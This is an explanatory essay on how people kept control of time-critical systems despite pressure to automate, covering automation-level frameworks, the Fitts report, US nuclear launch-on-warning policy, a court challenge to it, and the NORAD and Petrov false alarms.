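# Time-critical systems in which people kept control despite pressure to automate

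## What it means for people to stay in control when minutes or seconds count

A time-critical system is a combination of people and equipment in which a correct response loses its value if it comes late. Officers who watch for missile attacks work in such systems, as do air traffic controllers, railway signallers, the crews of air-defence warships and stock exchange staff. In all five fields, machines can sense and react faster than people, and somebody proposed handing decisions to them, tried it, or did it in part. People still kept some form of control, but the forms differ widely. A US president must personally authorise a nuclear launch, whereas stock exchange staff approve no individual trade but can halt the market.

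If machines act faster than people, why do people still hold any part of a task in which speed matters?

### The argument that speed will push people out

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), raised this worry early. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought that the supervisors of fast machines could end up like a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can brake, because they might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished.

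Writers on war also consider the pressure that comes from an opponent. CNAS's *Future of Warfare* (2015), testimony to the US Senate from a Washington think tank, describes war as a contest in which a slightly longer-range sensor or missile can decide who lives. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* discusses "hyperwar", fighting so fast that humans make almost none of the decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says military leaders will inevitably conclude that faster AI systems should replace human operators. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies similar reasoning to companies as well as armies.

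Put together, the general argument is that whoever keeps a slow human decision loses to a rival who does not. It has five premises:

1. A faster response beats a slower one by enough to settle the outcome.
2. The human decision is the slow step, so removing it makes the whole response faster.
3. The machine decides well enough that the time gained outweighs any extra errors.
4. At least one rival will remove the human decision, or the others will act on the fear that it will.
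5. No law, agreement or shared interest holds the rivals back.

If all five premises hold, automation will eventually replace people in every task where speed matters. Where people have kept control of a time-critical decision for decades, either at least one premise is false in that case or the process has not finished.

Some of the premises look doubtful even before anyone examines a case. Contrary to premise 1, speed does not settle every contest. Much military writing about tempo goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. According to an essay from CSIS, another Washington think tank, critics say Boyd's loop suits air-to-air combat but adds little at the strategic level, for instance in managing a nuclear standoff. Contrary to premise 2, slow human brains are not always the reason human decisions take long.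 According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), cyber operations are fast mainly at the tactical level. Above that level, much of the delay comes from finding out what the people with a stake in the operation want, and a superhuman machine would have to find that out too.

Premise 4 is stronger than it may look, because it does not depend on how good the machines are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also argues that fear of an adversary's AI may do more to speed up delegation than real advances in capability. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre making a similar point, that if AI-driven swarms worked, other militaries might have to copy them to survive. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, one of the more pessimistic sources, offers a proposal that counts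 against premise 5. It suggests that each nation might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, since fully autonomous enemy forces would be more dangerous than human ones. If governments accepted this reasoning, they would have the kind of shared interest that premise 5 rules out.

Two of the five fields, air traffic control and railway signalling, have no enemy. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) traced the pressure to automate controllers' work to three sources: the need for more safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology, and the wish to help the controller. Airlines run on thin margins, and short delays cost them a lot. Cost therefore creates pressure to automate, as a rival does in war, but probably less of it, since a country that keeps its human controllers risks delays rather than defeat.

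Forecasts of this kind have also been wrong before. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) recalled that analysts in the 1960s expected human performance to matter much less in combat, and judged such reports exaggerated. That is weak evidence about today's far more capable machines, but it is a reason to look at what happened in particular fields.

### Time budgets and the loop

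The time budget of a task is the time between the first sign of an event and the last moment at which a response still helps. Within it, someone or something has to notice the event, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out. The time left for a human choice is therefore:

time to decide = time budget − (time to notice + time to interpret + time to act)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two aircraft are converging and will come too close in 120 seconds. If a controller needs 70 seconds to spot and understand the conflict by eye, and the instruction takes 40 seconds to send and fly, the controller has 10 seconds to choose it. If software flags the conflict in 5 seconds, the controller has 75. People who argue that short deadlines require automating the decision overlook that fast machines can also give people more time to make it.

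The time people have to act can also shrink, and automation is one of the reasons. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, reports that congested regions can take more traffic only if each aircraft occupies less airspace. Aircraft then fly closer together, which leaves less time when something goes wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a similar concern that a race to build AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

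Three phrases describe a person's role in controlling a machine. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they watch and can stop the action, and out of the loop if they cannot intervene in time. A stop button alone does not keep a person on the loop, because they must also be able to use it in time. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

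A finer scale, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed and both National Research Council panels used, has ten levels of automation. They line up roughly with the three positions:

| Level | What the machine does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task | In the loop |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion | In the loop |
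| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | On the loop |
| 7–9 | Acts first and reports afterwards: always (7), on request (8), or only when its program calls for it (9) | Out of the loop for that action |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

At level 7, a person learns of an action too late to prevent it but may be able to prevent the next one. Over a long run of small actions, such as thousands of trades, that person is still on the loop in a useful sense.

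The National Research Council's 1997 panel also distinguished autonomy from authority. An autonomous machine runs by itself once someone has started it, while a machine with authority can do things that its operator cannot override. The Airbus A320 has software that keeps the aircraft within safe flight limits, and pilots can override it only by switching off certain flight control computers. On the Boeing 777, the crew can exceed the corresponding limits. A machine can have a great deal of authority with little autonomy, as when a device starts nothing on its own but blocks unsafe commands.

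### Four functions instead of one

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function has its own level of automation, from low to high, so a single level for the whole system doesn't show which functions people still control.

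The two converging aircraft show how this works:

- Acquiring information: radar and onboard equipment report position and height with almost no human effort, so automation is high.
- Analysing it: software projects both paths forward, estimates how long the aircraft have before they meet, and puts the most urgent pairs first. Automation is high here too.
- Selecting a decision: the controller chooses which aircraft should turn or climb, perhaps from a suggestion on the screen. That is level 1 without the suggestion and level 4 with it.
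- Carrying out the action: the controller speaks the instruction and the pilot flies it. Automation is low, though a data link could reduce the controller's part to one keystroke.

Such a system is not simply automated or not automated. According to the argument from speed, all four functions will gradually move to the top of the scale, but its premises may hold for only some of them.

The National Research Council's 1998 panel on air traffic control recommended high automation for gathering and presenting information. For choosing what to do, it accepted high automation only where uncertainty and risk were low, such as in handing an aircraft from one controller to the next. Sending an instruction to an aircraft is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For tasks like this, the panel wanted automation to do no more than suggest a preferred option,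 unless the design kept controllers alert, informed and practised enough to recover from a failure. The panel also rejected the availability of a technology as a reason to use it.

In air traffic control, missile warning and air defence, the decisions that must be made fastest are often also the most dangerous. The argument from speed implies that machines should take over these decisions first, but the panel's risk criterion implies that they should take them over last.

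### The Fitts report

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) strongly influenced the practice of dividing work between people and machines function by function. The report was written for the US board then planning the future of air traffic control, one of the five fields. It compared what people and machines each do better, in what engineers still call the "Fitts list". Machines were rated better in speed, power, routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing several things at once, and people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement.

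Even in ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control. In one set of flight experiments, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin, or 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground instead of the instruments. An automatic pilot would have responded much faster.

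Fitts and colleagues nevertheless did not conclude that people should leave the system. They set out four possible designs: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic machinery with people performing the critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. They criticized the human monitor design most sharply, because people who watch a machine for long periods become bored and inattentive. To take over in an emergency, a monitor would also need to know the traffic picture from some time before the emergency began, and passive watching is a poor way to keep up with it. Later researchers studied a related weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the machine misses.

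So the psychologists proposed that machines should monitor people, rather than the other way round. For example, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Their precedent was the railways, which had long ago left people to keep traffic moving and relied mainly on machines to watch for collisions. The psychologists were firm about the principle but listed the claim that people monitor badly as a hypothesis for further testing, and the chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers to dispute it.

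Machines now do much of the perceiving and reasoning that the list reserved for people, and Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do. If people stayed in control only because machines could not yet do certain tasks, every technical advance would weaken that control. Where people have stayed in control through several generations of computers, it must be at least partly for other reasons.

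### Five arrangements for keeping control

A fast system with a person in it counts as evidence against the argument from speed only if somebody proposed automating the decision with equipment that could plausibly do it, and people then refused, limited or reversed the step. This excludes tasks that nobody knew how to automate. It also excludes the car airbag, which a sensor fires within a small fraction of a second, because nobody is asking for drivers to approve it first.

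Tasks that machines have taken over completely are easy to overlook. The National Research Council's 1997 panel defined automation as a machine doing what a person used to do, and noted that people stop calling it automation once the transfer is complete, as with automatic lifts and electric starter motors. Five fields that stand out because people kept control therefore cannot show how often people keep it. They can refute the claim that speed always removes people from control, and can help to explain why it sometimes does not.

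In these five fields, people hold on to control in five ways:

- A person authorises: under launch on warning, the firing of nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands, nothing leaves its silo without a human order.
- A person decides with machine advice: an air traffic controller sees warnings and suggestions and chooses the instruction.
- A person directs and a machine can refuse: a railway signaller chooses routes, and interlocking, equipment that makes it impossible to set conflicting ones, blocks the unsafe choices.
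- A person sets rules in advance: a warship's crew specifies which approaching objects its air-defence system may engage and how automatically.
- A person can stop a running system: exchange or brokerage staff cut off a faulty trading program or halt the market.

A person who authorises, decides or directs must do so within the time available. When that is too short for a person to think, the obvious way to keep some control is to act earlier, by setting rules before the time starts to run, or later, by stopping the machine after it has begun to act.

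| Field | First sign | Last useful moment | Approximate time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch on warning | Sensors detect missile launches | The first warheads land | Up to about 30 minutes, with perhaps 10 or fewer for the president's decision |
| Air traffic control | Two flight paths converge | The aircraft can no longer turn or climb clear | Several minutes, or under one if the controller notices late |
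| Railway signalling | A train approaches a junction | The driver has to start braking | Usually minutes; seconds for a late change |
| Naval air defence | Radar picks up an approaching aircraft or missile | The ship's weapons can no longer stop it | Several minutes for an aircraft; under a minute for a low-flying missile |
| Stock exchanges | A program misfires or prices lurch | Losses become too large to absorb | A fraction of a second for one trade; seconds to minutes to stop a faulty program |

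These figures are orders of magnitude, since the time available depends on distance, speed and how early the first sign appears. Time alone does not determine the form of control. A signaller and an air traffic controller may both have minutes to act, but the signaller's equipment blocks an unsafe command, while the controller's usually only warns of one.

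## How the United States kept nuclear launch on warning a human decision

A missile fired from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and an accurate one could destroy American missiles still in their silos. During the 1960s and 1970s the United States acquired the ability to launch on warning, and in October 1979 planners added this option to the nuclear war plan. The country did not adopt automatic launch, in which sensors or computers would fire the missiles with no human decision.

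People often confused launch on warning with automatic launch. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, a critical article written after a run of computer errors in the warning system, described a scheme in which machines alone would decide whether to fire. Official usage was also inconsistent. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, explains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for confirmation. The Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Terminology* notes that few groups have tried to use such terms consistently.

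In both versions a person gave the order, though not necessarily the president. Top commanders had also been delegated authority in advance to order a launch, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later criticized the policy.

### From detection to launch

Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, described how the American warning system worked. For missiles fired from Soviet territory, the sequence ran roughly like this:

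- Within a minute, satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines.
- After a few minutes, computers finish processing the satellite data. Duty officers at NORAD, the command that runs the warning system, compare notes with Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.
- At about 15 minutes, radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain pick up the missiles, halfway through their flight.
- If the radars agree with the satellites, the president confers with senior officials and decides.
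- By about 23 minutes the order has to go out, if the American missiles need seven minutes to get clear.
- At about 30 minutes, the first warheads land.

The officers' discussions had three formal levels. The Missile Display Conference was routine, the Threat Assessment Conference was more serious, and the Missile Attack Conference brought in the president. By 1987 no Missile Attack Conference had ever been held. Even the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 led to nothing higher than a Threat Assessment Conference.

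Estimates of how long the last stage took, from order to launch, differ. In the 1970s, analysts at the aircraft and missile maker McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the order and another 11 for the crews to receive, check and carry it out. Much of that delay was deliberate, because Air Force doctrine held every crew back until all were ready. Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew from 1972 to 1974, told the National Security Archive that the analysts were wrong and that crews needed three minutes at most. The 11-minute figure may have been the standard in the late 1960s. A 1975 report from RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, which fits Blair's figure better.

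Subtracting the two launch estimates from the two warning times gives the time left for judgement:

| Warning time | If launching takes 7 minutes | If launching takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes (satellites) | 23 minutes left to interpret and decide | 15 minutes left |
| About 15 minutes (radar alone) | 8 minutes left | Nothing left |

In practice, a president would have had less time than the top row shows. NORAD's procedures called for a second, independent kind of sensor to confirm an attack, and the radars could not do so until the missiles were halfway through their flight. Waiting for that confirmation, the best check against a false alarm, would have used up half the time budget and left the president about eight minutes, even with satellites.

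Missiles from submarines near the coast left far less time. A Pentagon report from 1981 considered a case in which attacks on the American command system began only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No available combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. Although the short time favored handing the decision to a machine, the Reagan administration instead pushed for improvements to command and communications. Some arrangements remained secret, however, and Borning noted speculation that in a crisis forces might switch to a mode in which missiles would be launched if communications stayed down for long enough.

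### What officials objected to

The idea of launching on warning is about as old as the long-range missile. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, told him that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them.

In a 1960 study of missile defence and warning, the National Security Council's Planning Board pointed out that commanders can recall a bomber sent up on a false alarm, but not a ballistic missile. The Board thought it "questionable" that American doctrine would ever allow such missiles to be launched solely on a warning system's alert, and "essential" to avoid launching them by mistake. It also doubted that the new radars, or the systems planned to follow them, could give reliable early warning.

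Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, objected to launch on warning as a policy, although he thought there was enough time to carry it out. In November 1961 he assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. When General Bernard Schriever argued that a proposed warning satellite would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was "furious", according to a witness. He reportedly said that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. This account is one person's later recollection, but McNamara did refuse to deploy the satellites in August 1962. He considered them expensive and duplicative, and thought that stronger silos made early warning less important.

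Strategic Air Command's own history for 1968 records the clearest case of political objections outweighing military advantage. The command's planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the American missile fields to stop the missiles from flying out. They concluded that "fire on warning" was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", probably because it would have reduced the president's control. They hoped that better sensors and quicker procedures for getting a presidential decision might weaken the objections.

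In 1969 the White House attacked launch on warning for a different reason. Opponents of missile defence, among them Senator Albert Gore Sr., had suggested it as another way to protect American missiles from a surprise attack. The Nixon administration wanted missile defence, so it had a motive to find fault with the alternative. But the briefing paper that Lawrence Lynn, a National Security Council analyst, prepared for Henry Kissinger supported the objection with figures. Half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. A new satellite might do much better, with perhaps one false alarm a year, but even that rate was too high for a system that could start a nuclear war.

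Two American arms negotiators made similar objections to launch on warning in 1970. Gerard Smith asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should plan to fire on "the possibly fallible reading of signals". Paul Nitze, who was much more hawkish, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he thought the United States could "be forced" into it if its missiles became vulnerable enough.

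These officials accepted that a faster launch would save missiles, but they doubted that the warning would be good enough to justify an act nobody could undo. In the papers, they argue almost entirely about how quickly a person should decide, rather than about removing the person. The papers are therefore good evidence of strong resistance to a faster launch, but weaker evidence that anyone seriously considered automatic launch and rejected it.

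### The case for being able to launch on warning

Supporters argued that the ability to launch on warning made a Soviet attack less likely. If Soviet planners were certain that American missiles would stay in their silos, they could expect a surprise attack with accurate warheads to destroy many of them, leaving the president to retaliate with the rest. But if the United States might launch the missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived, the attack could hit empty silos and bring a much larger retaliation. Harold Brown, a physicist and later President Carter's defence secretary, thought this would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition.

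The United States did not have to promise to launch on warning for the option to deter an attack. General Ellis of Strategic Air Command told Congress that an enemy who could not rule the option out would always have to plan for it. In the early 1970s, Brown wanted the capability without a "doctrine" that committed the United States to using it, and he expected the country to have it fairly easily by the middle of the decade. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, argued that the option also let a president with good warning respond to an attack as it developed, instead of absorbing it and retaliating with the weapons that survived.

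Supporters also responded to the false-alarm objection by arguing that satellites and radars measure different things, so a fault in one should not appear in the other. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of matching false alarms at the same moment "infinitesimal".

I find the deterrence argument strong and this last argument weak.

Although the two sensors may fail independently, a crisis can affect how people interpret both. Borning pointed out that officers who already half expected an attack would be slower to dismiss a warning. K. Wayne Smith, a National Security Council analyst, objected that Brown's proposal could encourage either side to act too soon in a crisis. Whether the option made war less likely overall depended on how probable a deliberate Soviet attack was compared with a convincing false alarm, and nobody knew either probability.

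Deterrence is also a weaker argument for automatic launch than it may seem. If the mere possibility of a launch was enough to deter the Soviet Union, the United States already had most of the benefit with a person deciding. A machine that was sure to fire would have made the threat a little more certain than a president who might hesitate, but it would also have removed the last check on a false alarm.

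A plan by the physicist Richard Garwin came closer to automation than the official options. He proposed launching about 50 Minuteman missiles, and only if the American submarine force had become vulnerable. The missiles could fly unarmed until they received a coded command to arm. The response would be fixed in advance, so the national leadership would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, people would keep the analysis but give up choosing the response.

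Garwin calculated that random signals would almost never imitate a valid launch code. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it left out the likelier failures. Garwin's plan relied on infrared satellites alone, without radar to confirm what they detected. The Soviet Union would also see 50 missiles coming and have no way to know that they were unarmed.

### How the option entered the war plan

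In the mid-1970s, officials wanted the Soviet Union to believe that the United States could launch on warning, but they did not want to announce it. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called the posture "accident prone". Kissinger replied that the government could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. The Air Force later planned to show that the system worked by firing a Minuteman missile from California in response to a satellite warning, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the demonstration.

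Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was cutting the time it needed to launch its missiles. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

The Carter administration reviewed launch on warning in 1978. Pentagon analysts agreed that it might strengthen deterrence, but did not agree that it could replace better-protected missiles. A president and every possible successor would need to understand the warning system thoroughly and be ready to decide almost at once. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass very quickly to someone else who was still alive and had been well briefed. The analysts wrote that the president could decide in a few minutes, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

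Planners included the option anyway, as an interim measure, in the war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979. William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, wrote a memo urging Brzezinski to have the option withdrawn. Odom considered the warning system "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also objected that the missiles would mostly hit Soviet silos that would already be empty. If the president ordered a bigger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave could destroy many of the warheads in the second. Brzezinski probably never passed the memo on.

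President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 set out a compromise in 1981. The United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. The directive did require readiness to launch bombers on warning, since their crews could still turn back, a distinction the Planning Board had drawn in 1960.

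In practice, the United States may have leaned further towards a quick launch than the directive did. Blair told Congress in the 1980s that the country relied heavily on launch on warning because it had little confidence that its command system could absorb an attack and still retaliate. A person still had to give the order, but the whole organisation had practised on the assumption that the person would give it.

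### Weapons that could wait

Launching on warning is urgent only for weapons that an attack would destroy. If enough weapons can survive, the president can still retaliate after the first warhead lands, and so can wait for proof of an attack. The United States had three main ways to give the president that time.

In 1962 McNamara cited hardened silos as a way for missiles to survive an attack. Silos lost value as missiles grew more accurate. Borning gives a typical miss distance of about 350 metres for a newer Soviet missile, against 1,400 metres for an older one. Submarines at sea were better protected, because greater accuracy does not help against a target whose position is unknown. In 1970 Nitze listed giving up land-based missiles and moving entirely to sea as one option. Bombers had to leave their bases quickly, but taking off did not commit anyone to an attack, so the crews could act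 on a doubtful warning while the president waited for a better one.

These forces weaken the claim that the faster side must win. A Soviet first strike could destroy silos without preventing retaliation, so the United States could rely on a slower human decision. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land and had less of this protection.

However, an attack on Washington and the communications network could leave surviving submarines without orders. Blair wanted the United States to fix this weakness and then adopt a rule of "no immediate second use", under which it would hold back any offensive response for 24 hours after an attack. The government spent money on communications but also kept the option to launch on warning. American doctrine called for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each to be able to retaliate, so the most vulnerable of the three still created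 pressure to launch quickly.

### Johnson v. Weinberger

In February 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London living in California, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, asking a federal court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Johnson argued that a launch on warning could start one before Congress had any chance to act. He also argued that the time available was too short for the president or anyone else to make a competent judgement. If so, a procedure that included a person could still, in effect, leave the decision to a computer.

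The district court dismissed the case in July 1984, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard Johnson's appeal a year later. The government's lawyer argued that the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic questions to the president and Congress, that Congress had funded the work, and that judges had no workable standard for deciding such a case. He did not defend launch on warning as wise, but he agreed when one of the judges suggested that the ability to respond might itself deter an attack.

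By 1987 Johnson had another suit before the federal court in San Francisco, this time also claiming that the short deadlines passed the president's powers to subordinates. In 1988 Judge Beezer wrote the appeals court's opinion on a challenge to launch on warning. Later presidents kept launch on warning as an option despite the litigation.

Johnson's claim about time was plausible for a submarine attack, where 3.5 minutes left no room for a decision. It was less convincing for missiles launched from Soviet territory, which left a president several minutes even after radar confirmation. That may still be too little time to judge whether a warning is real, and a court would have had trouble deciding how many minutes the Constitution requires.

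### Missile defence and the first 90 seconds

Johnson's lawyer told the appeals judges that the suit did not cover weapons that only intercept incoming missiles. This exception mattered because Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down missiles, raised the question of automatic decisions more directly than launch on warning did.

The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are still burning and before it releases its warheads. According to a press article in the Reagan Library's collection (2025), that phase lasts about five minutes, after which a defence might face as many as 20,000 warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. The defence would have to start work within seconds. Borning estimated that it would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, which left almost no chance for national leaders to decide.

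Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who directed the programme, suggested to Congress that important parts of the system should go under automatic control only during a crisis, which would reduce the risk of an accident in peacetime. Borning objected that a crisis is the worst time for the system to go off by mistake, because the other side might take it for the start of an attack.

A mistaken interception would do less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike, at least if the interceptors carried no nuclear weapons. That helps explain why officials could discuss automating missile defence while insisting on a human order for retaliation, even though both had to begin with the same satellite warning.

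## False attack warnings, the Soviet Perimeter system and current pledges on AI

On 9 November 1979, less than six weeks after launch on warning entered the American war plan, screens at NORAD falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. More false alarms followed in May and June 1980. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist.

### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

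In the White House memos in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Harold Brown, by then defence secretary, explains the false alarm to President Carter. A simulated Soviet attack had got into the computer behind NORAD's live display, which automatically passed the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and NORAD's staff could not tell at first that this was a test.

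Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data straight from the sensors, and within a minute they noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle of the three levels, and in under six minutes its members had established that there was no attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off in the meantime, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated.

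According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo, or with what NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart, which was that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

Test software had moved into NORAD's live display, though newspapers wrongly reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD could never reproduce the error. It had previously asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one. After the alarm, Brown told Carter that nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Brown found the episode reassuring overall, since people had overridden the computer's mistake. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with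 a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point and complained of "complacency" about false alerts.

### A failed chip, June 1980

The next alarms came from NORAD's test of its lines to the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent them a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, told the Senate that a faulty 46-cent chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

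Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, used declassified papers to reconstruct the night of 3 June on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The sources differ by a minute or so, but in Washington time the sequence was roughly this:

- 2:25: Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200.
- 2:27: The command orders its bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines.
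- 2:28: NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. The crews soon shut down their engines but stay on board.
- 2:31: The same screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- 2:37: The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. Two minutes later its duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level.
- 2:40: NORAD assesses the information as false.
- 2:49: The duty officer nevertheless moves up to a Threat Assessment Conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
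- 2:57: The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command stands down a minute later.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had recognised within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

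NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false numbers appeared again. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. The Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but the bomber alert lasted 17 minutes.

The repairs covered checking procedures as well as the suspect chip. NORAD removed missile numbers from its test message and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to other posts. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but under most conditions now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. Brown told Carter that the chip could not be made to fail again in tests, and that an unrelated malfunction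 might one day cause another false alarm.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

According to Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defence secretary, Zbigniew Brzezinski said that his assistant William Odom woke him at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, and waited for confirmation. Odom rang back to say that the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

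Sources disagree about which night this was. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's remark that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, gives 3 June 1980 but attributes the alarm to simulation software, which caused the November alarm. The June date fits the time of the call better, and Odom wrote that he monitored that night's conference call and found it "eerie". He also took a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 about a supposed missile off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Gates was repeating another man's memory years later, and the story may combine more than one night.

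### Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the centre near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he remembered a siren, a red screen with the word "launch", and a computer that rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike".

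The probable cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, where it would have looked like engine exhaust.

Petrov had no such explanation at the time. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. By one of his accounts, he phoned his superiors after two minutes and told them that the computer had failed. Kimball and others write that he refused to pass the alert on, but it had probably gone up automatically, and Petrov added his own opinion that it was false. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) says the alert had already reached the General Staff.

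It is doubtful that this opinion prevented a war. In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig accepts Petrov's account and praises his decision, but points out that at least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm. Soviet planners also expected to absorb an attack before retaliating. Podvig thinks that, on a warning, the General Staff would at most have sent a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate, and that no missile would have been launched before warheads exploded on Soviet soil.

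The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) goes further and describes the night as routine. It says that the satellites were still being tested and that analysing the alarm was not Petrov's job. Much of this rests on correspondence with one retired general, although the article shows that Petrov's interviews contradict one another. Podvig's argument is stronger, but he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

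In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different kind of orbit as a backup. Two satellites watching the same missile fields from very different angles could not be dazzled at the same time.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war. The electronics had failed, but people had judged the data correctly and taken no irreversible action. A commentator for Warrior Maven cites their report to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated".

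The officers also had frequent practice. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 147 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America, in addition to about 3,700 routine ones.

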